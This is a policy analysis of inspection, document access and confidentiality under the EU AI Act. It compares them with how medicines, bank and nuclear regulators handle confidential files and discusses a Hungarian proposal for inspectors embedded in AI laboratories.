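These powers took shape during the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that member states freed providers from having to answer simple requests but gave officials inspection powers comparable to those in competition law. That seems a reasonable exchange, because a company that ignores a simple request can still expect a binding decision or an inspection.

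#### What happens during an inspection

Suppose the model's developer also sells the hiring tool, and the AI Office inspects the developer's Dublin office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets officials enter the premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can arrive unannounced, because they only have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation when they conduct the inspection, but they must inform the national authority beforehand. If the company obstructs them, the Irish authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

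Some countries require a judge's permission for such a visit. The judge can check that the visit is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not demand the AI Office's file or question whether the investigation is needed. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

Officials may enter only premises in the EU. But a case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies suggests that a company's staff in Dublin might have to open files for them even if the engineers and their records are in San Francisco. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails stored in China. The president of the General Court refused to suspend the request. That ruling was interim, so it is only a rough guide.

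### Can an inspection reach papers about the model?

The developer's Dublin office might hold the hiring tool's bias tests in one folder and the underlying model's tests for biological risks in the next. The AI Office has no express power to inspect premises to check a model, so if it were there to check the hiring tool, it might be tempted to read both folders.

Officials can clearly obtain some documents about the model underlying a high-risk AI system. They can examine any material relevant to their task, and Annex IV requires the company to explain in the system's technical file how it developed the system. If the same company made both the system and the model, it can hardly describe the system's training data or weaknesses without describing the model's.

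But the inspection powers in Article 75a are for supervising AI systems. A recital in the European Union's amendment adds that the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a related specific one. Although the recital concerns the Office's powers over systems, not models, judges would probably apply the same idea if officials used an inspection of a hiring tool to avoid the conditions for evaluating a model, which include consulting the AI Board.

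*Deutsche Bahn* (2015), a competition case, shows how such an inspection could go wrong. The Commission inspected the German railway company over its electricity prices, but had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion involving a subsidiary. They found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission ordered further inspections, but the Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering them. The AI Office would risk a similar annulment if it told its inspectors to look out for biological tests while they examined a hiring tool.

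The likely result depends on what each paper has to do with hiring:

| Paper about the model | Could officials inspecting the hiring tool read it? |
|---|---|
| Tests of whether the model treats men and women differently | Yes |
| Description of the model's training data | Yes, so far as it affects bias or accuracy |
| Attacks that make the model ignore its instructions | Yes, because an applicant could hide such an attack in a CV |
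| Protection of the weights against theft | Probably not |
| Results of biological tests | No |
| Plans for the next model | No, unless the company will use it in the tool |

If officials come across evidence of an unrelated breach, they can request the documents under Article 91. Information from an inspection may be used only for the Act's purposes, but that rule wouldn't prevent the request because model providers' duties are in the same Act.

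#### When another company made the model

An inspector examining the Spanish start-up can get only the documents that the start-up has. These should include some about the model, because Article 25 requires the start-up to agree in writing with the model's developer on the information and technical access it needs to comply. This applies even if the model is open-source, although suppliers of other open-source components are exempt. Since the 2026 amendment, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the agreement doesn't provide the information the inspector needs, she can ask the AI Office for it.

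An employer could also set up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants without the start-up. The employer may then become the provider of a high-risk system, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and have to write the technical file. The chatbot's developer must provide documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers will probably prohibit this in their terms of use, leaving the employer unable to complete the file.

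### Police and migration authorities

*Article 78* has a special rule for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration, such as software that a police force writes to assess the reliability of evidence. The technical file must stay on the authority's premises. Supervisors can still see it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read the file or the copy.

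The rule doesn't apply if a police force buys the software from a company. In that case, the company keeps the file and has to hand it over like any other provider. The rule also doesn't apply if the force builds its own tool to screen the CVs of job applicants, because hiring is a different category in Annex III.

The supervisor for AI systems used by police and migration authorities must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. When a biometric system intended for these authorities needs an outside check, the supervisor does it instead of a private certifier. Confidential exchanges between national authorities and the Commission may not include sensitive operational data, such as details that could endanger a criminal case.

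Article 77 entitles equality bodies to documentation they need, but under the clearance rule in Article 78, only cleared staff of the supervisor may read a file that the police wrote. An equality body that suspects a police system of discriminating could instead ask the supervisor to test the system, and the supervisor could share the results without sharing the file.

The AI Office is unlikely to see such files. The amendment was meant to leave national supervisors in charge of systems that police and border authorities provide, but the exception applies only "insofar as" the systems fall under Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions. Read literally, it would never cover a police force. The drafters probably meant to include Article 74(8), the paragraph on police and migration systems. The mistake should rarely matter, because the AI Office would normally become responsible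 only if the force had also developed the general-purpose model on which the system is based.

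## How medicines, banking and nuclear regulators read confidential files

Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear power plants have worked with confidential company files for decades. Comparing their rules with the AI Act helps separate the limits that come with AI from those EU legislators chose.

The table compares five regimes. The medicines row covers the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses most new medicines for the whole EU. The banking row covers the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the nuclear row the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

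| What the regulator supervises | Is the file a condition of operating? | Does the regulator need consent? | Can it test the claims itself? | Who else may read the file? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines (EMA) | Yes, the company needs approval before sale | No, once the company has applied | Partly, through inspections and laboratory tests | Experts from national agencies | Redacted clinical reports |
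| Large banks (ECB) | Yes, for the licence and then continuously | No | Yes, including on the bank's premises | Other financial supervisors; courts in some cases | Very little of the supervisor's file |
| US nuclear plants (NRC) | Yes, the company needs a licence | No | Yes, with its own calculations and inspectors at the plant | Contractors, other officials and parties to a case, under protective terms | Most of the application, without trade secrets and security details |
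| General-purpose models (AI Office) | No approval needed | Given by signing the Code; not needed for a formal request | Yes, under Article 92 | Appointed experts, some panel members and, in part, national authorities | Summaries, where necessary |
| High-risk AI systems (mostly national authorities) | The file must exist before sale, but usually nobody outside has to approve it | No | Yes, with conditions for source code | Certifiers, and equality bodies through the authority | An entry in an EU database |

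### Medicines

A company can't sell a new medicine in the EU without an authorisation. To get one, it has to submit a full dossier on how it makes the medicine and what happened in laboratory tests and human trials. The EMA's expert committee assesses the dossier, and the Commission makes the final decision.

The committee has up to 210 days. If it finds a gap, it sends the company questions and stops the clock until the answers arrive, so a company that doesn't answer delays its own product. By contrast, an AI developer that ignores a request under Article 91 can keep selling its model while the Commission prepares a fine.

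The company also has to prove that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The EU authorised Translarna, a treatment for a severe muscle disease, in 2014 on condition that its maker, PTC Therapeutics, supplied more evidence. Later trials did not confirm that it worked, and in 2025 the Commission refused to renew the authorisation. By contrast, the Commission would need grounds of its own to take an AI model off the market, not just a lack of evidence that the model was safe.

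The EMA can check a company's evidence only in limited ways. It can ask an official laboratory to test samples, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites, including some outside the EU. But it does not run its own trials, so it depends on the company's results much as the AI Office depends on a developer's.

Drug companies have less freedom than AI developers to choose a flattering measure. Before a trial starts, the authorities must approve a plan stating what the researchers will measure. If the company later reports something else, the assessors can see the change. An AI developer can decide after a test whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure. The AI Office could adopt the medical practice with fairly little effort by asking companies to write down their scoring rules before each important test.

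More officials also read a medicines dossier than a Model Report. Experts from two national agencies usually lead the assessment, and every member state has a seat on the committee. A national AI authority gets information about a model only when it needs that information for its own tasks.

#### Publishing the clinical reports

Under Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the EMA publishes the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request. Companies propose redactions and the EMA decides whether to accept them. Readers have to agree not to use the reports to seek approval for a rival medicine.

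The EMA suspended most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023 for medicines with new active substances. Reviewing redactions takes a lot of staff time, which would be a problem for the AI Office too.

People can also request documents that the EMA has not published, under the same access law that applies to the Commission. In 2015 the EMA decided to give a third party a redacted clinical study report on Translarna. PTC Therapeutics challenged the decision in court, arguing that the whole report was legally presumed to be confidential. The drug company MSD brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

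Both companies lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an EU body may rely on a general presumption of secrecy, but can always examine each document instead, as the EMA had done.

The companies had also failed to show that release would harm their business. Before the agency decides, a company that objects must identify the passages concerned and explain what the data are, what they are for and how someone could misuse them. The judges disregarded witness statements that the companies submitted after the decision.

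Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, notes that the Court departed from the opinion of its Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule. Companies still kept some protection. Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020) points out that the reports could still contain commercial secrets, and that the Court remarked that the harm need not be "serious", though it must be concrete and reasonably foreseeable.

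For AI, the ruling matters most if the Commission wants to release part of a Model Report, because the developer couldn't stop it by claiming that the whole report was secret. The ruling would be less help to a journalist whose request the Commission has refused. The Court let the institution choose between presuming that a document is confidential and reviewing it individually, at least for documents where judges accept such a presumption.

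The companies also argued that releasing the reports would interfere with later decisions on generic copies of their medicines. The Court rejected this argument because those were separate decisions and the EMA's procedure for the original medicine had already closed. The AI Office's supervision of a model has no such closing date, so officials could claim for years that disclosure would disturb their work.

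#### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is speed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more models within the next three weeks. A 210-day assessment of Astra starting on its release date would have run until 1 April 2027, even without a pause for questions.

A medicine also treats particular diseases, so researchers can test it on people who have them, and it stays the same after approval. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer can change it every few weeks, so an approval might describe a version that customers no longer receive.

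Publishing AI safety documents is riskier than publishing clinical trial reports. EU law stops makers of generic medicines from relying on the original company's trial data for eight years, even if they can read it. AI developers have no similar protection. If the Commission published a new method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a competitor could copy it immediately. Few readers could hurt anyone with a clinical trial report, but an attacker could use a published list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

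These objections are good reasons not to copy Policy 0070 for whole Model Reports, but they are less relevant to whether a developer should have to hand over its evidence before it starts selling.

### Banking

A bank needs a licence, and supervision continues after it gets one. The ECB directly supervises more than 100 large banks and assigns a team to each. The banks send it figures on their capital, their loans and how quickly they could raise cash, in standard formats and often every quarter. By comparison, a signatory to the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a report when it releases a model and may have to update that report only every six months.

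The ECB can also send inspectors to a bank without the bank's consent. Banks use their own statistical models, called internal models, to estimate how much money they might lose, and a bank that estimates lower losses can hold less capital. The ECB's review of these models is the closest parallel to checking an AI developer's tests. For this review, it carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021. Its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital they need, by about 12%, or €275 billion.

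Many of the banks' choices about data and methods favoured them, though the banks had not necessarily lied. The AI Office is likely to find the same pattern when it repeats developers' safety tests. It can't correct the result by ordering a company to hold more capital, so it would have to argue about each safeguard.

Financial supervisors can also often question more people than the Commission can under the AI Act. The 2004 EU directive on investment firms, since replaced, required that supervisors be able to obtain any document and demand information from "any person". Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents only from the model's provider.

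#### Why banking supervisors keep so much secret

Banking supervisors have an unusual reason for publishing very little about individual banks. If depositors learn that a supervisor is worried about a bank, they may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it could have recovered.

Even so, not everything in a financial supervisor's file is confidential. Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. After the company became insolvent in 2005, he asked BaFin, the German financial supervisor, for auditors' reports and BaFin's own papers and correspondence about the company, but BaFin refused.

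The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018) that the whole file was not automatically secret. Under the 2004 directive, information was confidential only if it was not already public and disclosing it was likely to harm the company that supplied it, a third party or the system of supervision.

Still, the Court reasoned that companies and supervisors have to trust that confidential information will stay confidential, because otherwise companies may be less willing to share it. The Commission relied on similar reasoning in the ByteDance case.

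The judges also held that a supervisor must assess confidentiality when someone asks for the information, whatever its status when the company supplied it. Business secrets that are at least five years old normally lose their protection, unless the company shows that the information is still an essential part of its commercial position or that of an interested third party.

The five-year rule would have a mixed effect on a Model Report delivered on 1 March 2027:

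| Part of the report | Would it probably still be secret on 1 March 2032? |
|---|---|
| The developer's plans for the next six months | No, because the six months ended in 2027 |
| The design of a filter that the developer still uses | Yes, if the developer shows that the design still matters to its business |
| Prompts that also defeat newer models | Yes, because their secrecy protects the public |
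| Scores of a model that the developer has withdrawn | Probably not, unless they reveal something about current models |

The rule covers only commercial reasons for secrecy. The Court expressly excluded information about how supervisors work, so the AI Office could presumably keep its own test questions secret for as long as it used them.

*Baumeister* interprets a directive on investment firms, so it does not bind anyone who applies the AI Act. But the Court took the five-year rule from earlier competition cases, so the rule is easier to extend to another field. *Handle with Care?* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, also describes implications beyond finance.

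The case may matter more for national authorities than for the Commission. The Court contrasted the directive, which sets out what supervisors must keep secret, with the EU's law on access to documents, which is meant to open the Commission's files as widely as possible. It left member states free to protect a supervisor's whole file or to release the parts that aren't confidential. If judges read Article 78 the same way, one country's authority might give an applicant a passage about a hiring tool while another's refuses.

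After the judgment, BaFin told its staff that they should normally decide on confidentiality document by document. Its *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG* recommends an index that lists each document and whether it is confidential. The AI Office would save work by starting such an index when a report arrives, while the people who wrote the report still remember why each passage is sensitive.

#### When someone wants to sue

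The Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that financial supervisors may have to disclose even secret information so that someone can defend themselves or bring a civil claim. Authorities and courts must weigh the interests on each side. One of the cases concerned Enzo Buccioni, who had lost part of his savings in an Italian bank that went into liquidation and wanted the supervisor's documents to decide whether to sue.

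Article 78 of the AI Act mentions duties to provide information under criminal law, but not civil claims. Someone harmed by a chatbot might do better to seek evidence from the developer than from a regulator. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

#### Objections to the comparison

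Bank supervisors can add up loans and compare one bank's capital with another's because banks report in common units. AI developers have no agreed unit for the danger a model poses, so quarterly reporting could produce scores that nobody can compare.

The reason for secrecy is also different. Bad news about a bank can make depositors panic and the bank collapse. News that a model had failed a safety test might drive away some customers, but it wouldn't cause a similar collapse, so the risk of panic can't justify keeping developers' results secret. The risk of misuse can justify secrecy, but for fewer pages.

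Strict secrecy can also protect a supervisor from criticism. Baumeister wanted documents about how BaFin had supervised a company that was cheating its customers. Without them, an investor will struggle to find out whether the officials missed something. If the AI Office read a Model Report and overlooked a serious weakness, the public would struggle to find out too.

### Nuclear power

An American company can't run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the NRC. Its application includes a safety analysis, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and the equipment that would prevent or contain them. NRC engineers check the analysis and can run their own computer calculations. In other countries, people often call such a document a safety case. The Code's Model Report resembles one, since it has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

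#### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. According to the NRC, each operating plant has two of these resident inspectors.

US nuclear inspectors can examine the plant itself as well as its documents. US rules have long entitled them to an office at the plant and, once they have met the security and safety requirements, to immediate access on the same terms as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector who reads in a log that a pump passed its test can therefore go and look at the pump.

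An inspector who works among a plant's staff for years may start to see things their way, so the NRC has traditionally limited how long inspectors can stay at one site.

The programme is now shrinking. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved what it called a leaner, more risk-focused oversight process. It argues that some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says that the NRC kept eight of the resident inspectors' procedures and dropped five, moving the most important parts of those five into other procedures. Across the whole programme, according to Morgan Lewis, the NRC cut resources by about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections.

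The NRC may be right that these inspections were wasteful. But inspectors may have found few problems because operators expected to be checked and so kept their equipment in order. The inspectors' legal access hasn't changed much, but they will use it less.

#### A trade secret can lose to the public interest

The NRC publishes most of what companies send it. To keep something secret, a company has to follow the procedure in a federal rule, 10 CFR 2.390 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*).

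The company must ask for confidentiality when it submits the document. It must mark the pages concerned, give the legal reason beside each sensitive passage and, as far as possible, put the sensitive material in a separate document. It must also send a sworn statement (an affidavit), signed by a senior manager, that describes the specific harm publication would cause. If another firm owns the secret, that firm must supply the affidavit.

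The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may publish documents that a company hasn't marked as confidential, without checking them for secrets. The AI Act's rules are more lenient, because a company normally risks losing protection only if it ignores a request to mark its secrets.

For marked documents, NRC staff consider whether the owner has kept the information confidential, whether companies customarily do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence and whether it is already available elsewhere. If the information is a trade secret, they then ask whether the public's right to understand the basis for a decision outweighs the company's competitive interest. If it does, the NRC can publish the trade secret, but it must first give its reasons and set a reasonable date for the release.

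The NRC can let contractors and other government officials read a document it withholds from the public, under a protective agreement. The parties to a case can read such a document under a protective order, much as outside advisers can in an AI Act case.

A company can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to return a document, but the NRC may keep it in several situations, for instance if the document helped to justify an official decision or someone has already requested it under freedom-of-information law. The AI Act has no explicit rule on whether a developer that leaves the Code of Practice can ask for its old Model Reports back, and a rule like the NRC's would settle this.

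The NRC treats security details separately, withholding information about a proposed plant's physical and cyber security. Under US law, people can read the more sensitive security information only if they pass a background check and need it for their work. Under the AI Act, an official or panel member who reads a list of biological test questions must keep it secret but doesn't need a background check, because Article 78 requires clearance only for certain police and migration files.

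The AI Office could adopt the affidavit without a new law by asking signatories to send a signed explanation with each Model Report of why each sensitive passage is sensitive and whose access to it would cause a problem. These explanations would help the Office handle later requests from journalists, national authorities and accused competitors. They would also make it more awkward for a company to mark every page as confidential.

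#### Objections to the comparison

Critics of nuclear regulation argue that careful licensing can stop an industry from growing. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* notes that only two reactors began operating under the previous licensing process in nearly 40 years. Cheap natural gas and huge cost overruns also discouraged construction, but anyone who proposes licences for AI models still has to explain how the licences would avoid the same result.

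The NRC has adopted a faster review process for new reactors. Its officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is a short wait for a reactor that might run for 60 years, but it could be longer than an AI model's commercial life.

Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. They can calculate how often a pump will fail and what happens to the fuel if it does, while a developer can't yet calculate how often its model will deceive a user in an untested situation. An official could therefore confirm that a Model Report follows the right format without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

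### Hungary's proposal for inspectors inside AI laboratories

Hungary wants the EU to create something close to resident inspectors for AI. It proposed this in an informal discussion paper in October 2026, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea again on 1 December as he arrived for a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels.

Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the plan would create a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from the EU. These experts could join a company's work while it was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping development of a model they considered dangerous.

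Other governments have asked for some of the same things. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

Tanács noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for independent outside experts to join in development and testing. Anthropic had already let METR's staff in. Tanács argues that company promises aren't enough and that governments have to take over such initiatives. The British institute's loss of early access in September supports his argument.

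#### What a team inside could see

An inspector inside an AI laboratory could learn things that never appear in a Model Report. She might hear that engineers had switched off a filter for one group of users, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, or see that a test had gone badly before anyone decided how to describe it. She could also ask the engineers why they had stopped testing, which Article 92 doesn't let officials do.

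The proposal goes further than the American system by letting FAST's experts stop a training run on their own authority. A resident inspector who finds a serious problem at a nuclear plant normally reports it to the NRC, which can order the plant to shut down. A mistaken order from FAST's experts could cost a company a great deal before a judge reviewed it. Leaving the decision to the Commission would be slower, but the company would get written reasons that it could challenge.

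#### What the EU would have to change

FAST would need new legislation unless companies agreed to let the team in. It would start work during the research and testing that the AI Act largely exempts, and the AI Office has no express power to inspect premises to check a model.

The largest AI laboratories are mostly in the United States, where EU officials can't exercise public powers without American permission. Under medicines law, inspectors from EU countries visit drug factories abroad, and a company that refuses to let them in may lose access to the EU market. The EU could similarly make access to a laboratory a condition of selling a model in Europe.

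A developer might then decide to release its model later in Europe, or not at all. The White House might also object, as it did to early testing in Britain. The EU and the United States have partly solved this problem for medicines by recognising each other's factory inspections. It would be easier for the EU to reach an agreement to rely on American inspectors in American laboratories than to get permission to send its own, but the EU would again depend on another government.

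#### Staff and secrets

Placing two inspectors at each of five companies would take ten people, about a quarter of the AI Office's safety unit as of June. That is manageable if the EU hires more staff but hard to justify otherwise. Virkkunen has said that proper testing needs highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

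Confidentiality would be harder to protect at AI companies than at nuclear plants. An expert who spent three years supervising one AI company and then moved to supervising its main rival would know the first company's research plans. If she stayed at one company, she might become too sympathetic to the people she supervised. Nuclear operators have less to lose from rotation because they don't compete to invent a better reactor every few months.

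The EU could reduce the problem by rotating inspectors between a laboratory and the AI Office's headquarters, and barring them from working for any developer for some time afterwards. The ban would make recruitment harder, since many of the best candidates would expect to work for a developer at some point.

### Which differences come from the technology

Fast releases explain why the AI Act does not require a review lasting 210 days, let alone 18 months. But the Code could still have set a deadline before release for the full Model Report, as it did for confirming the Framework. Instead, the AI Office may receive the report on the day of release or up to 15 business days later. A company has to finish its risk assessment before release anyway, so an earlier deadline would delay release mostly by the time needed to write up the assessment.

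Banks change every day too, so supervisors watch them continuously. This approach would probably suit AI better than a single approval. It would mean shorter, more frequent reports, such as a monthly note of new test results and safeguard failures, with a full Model Report when something important changed.

Having only a few leading developers makes close supervision cheaper, because the AI Office could assign a team to each company, but it makes anonymous publication harder. Under the directive at issue in *Baumeister*, supervisors could publish confidential information in a summary that did not identify any firm. An average across 100 banks reveals little about any one of them, but if the AI Office published an average for five AI companies, each could subtract its own figure and make a fair guess at its rivals'.

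Thousands of companies may sell high-risk AI systems. No public authority could read every technical file before sale, so the law had to rely partly on companies' own checks. Legislators made a political choice about which systems need an outside certificate. They did not require one for hiring tools, although a biased hiring tool can keep thousands of people from getting jobs.

Most leading AI developers are based outside the EU, and legislators chose to require less local presence from them than from foreign banks. A foreign bank that wants a full presence in the EU usually needs a licensed subsidiary, with managers and records that supervisors can reach. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model needs only an authorised representative who keeps a copy of the technical documentation. The Model Report and test logs can stay outside the EU, whether the developer is Californian or, like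 some companies the Commission has questioned, Chinese.

A stricter rule could require the representative to keep those records too. Officials could then get them inside the EU, even if a foreign government later objected. Developers would reasonably worry about a second copy of their most dangerous files, so the rule would have to exempt some of these files or set high standards for storing them.

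EU lawmakers also chose how to fund supervision. Banks pay fees that cover the cost of their supervision by the ECB, and very large online platforms pay the Commission a fee under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no regular fee for providers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to compete for staff within the EU's ordinary budget. A fee on the five or ten large developers, each with billions in revenue, could pay for many more evaluators at little cost to any of them. The fee would need a fixed formula so that a company couldn't cut the AI Office's budget by threatening to leave.

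Legislators chose a lighter system for AI because, when they negotiated the Act, nobody could say which test results should stop a model from going on sale, and they feared driving AI companies away from Europe. An approval based on poor tests might also have given the public false confidence. Uncertainty about tests is a weaker reason to limit the power to demand information, because officials who don't yet know what to look for need to see more evidence, including from people other than the provider.
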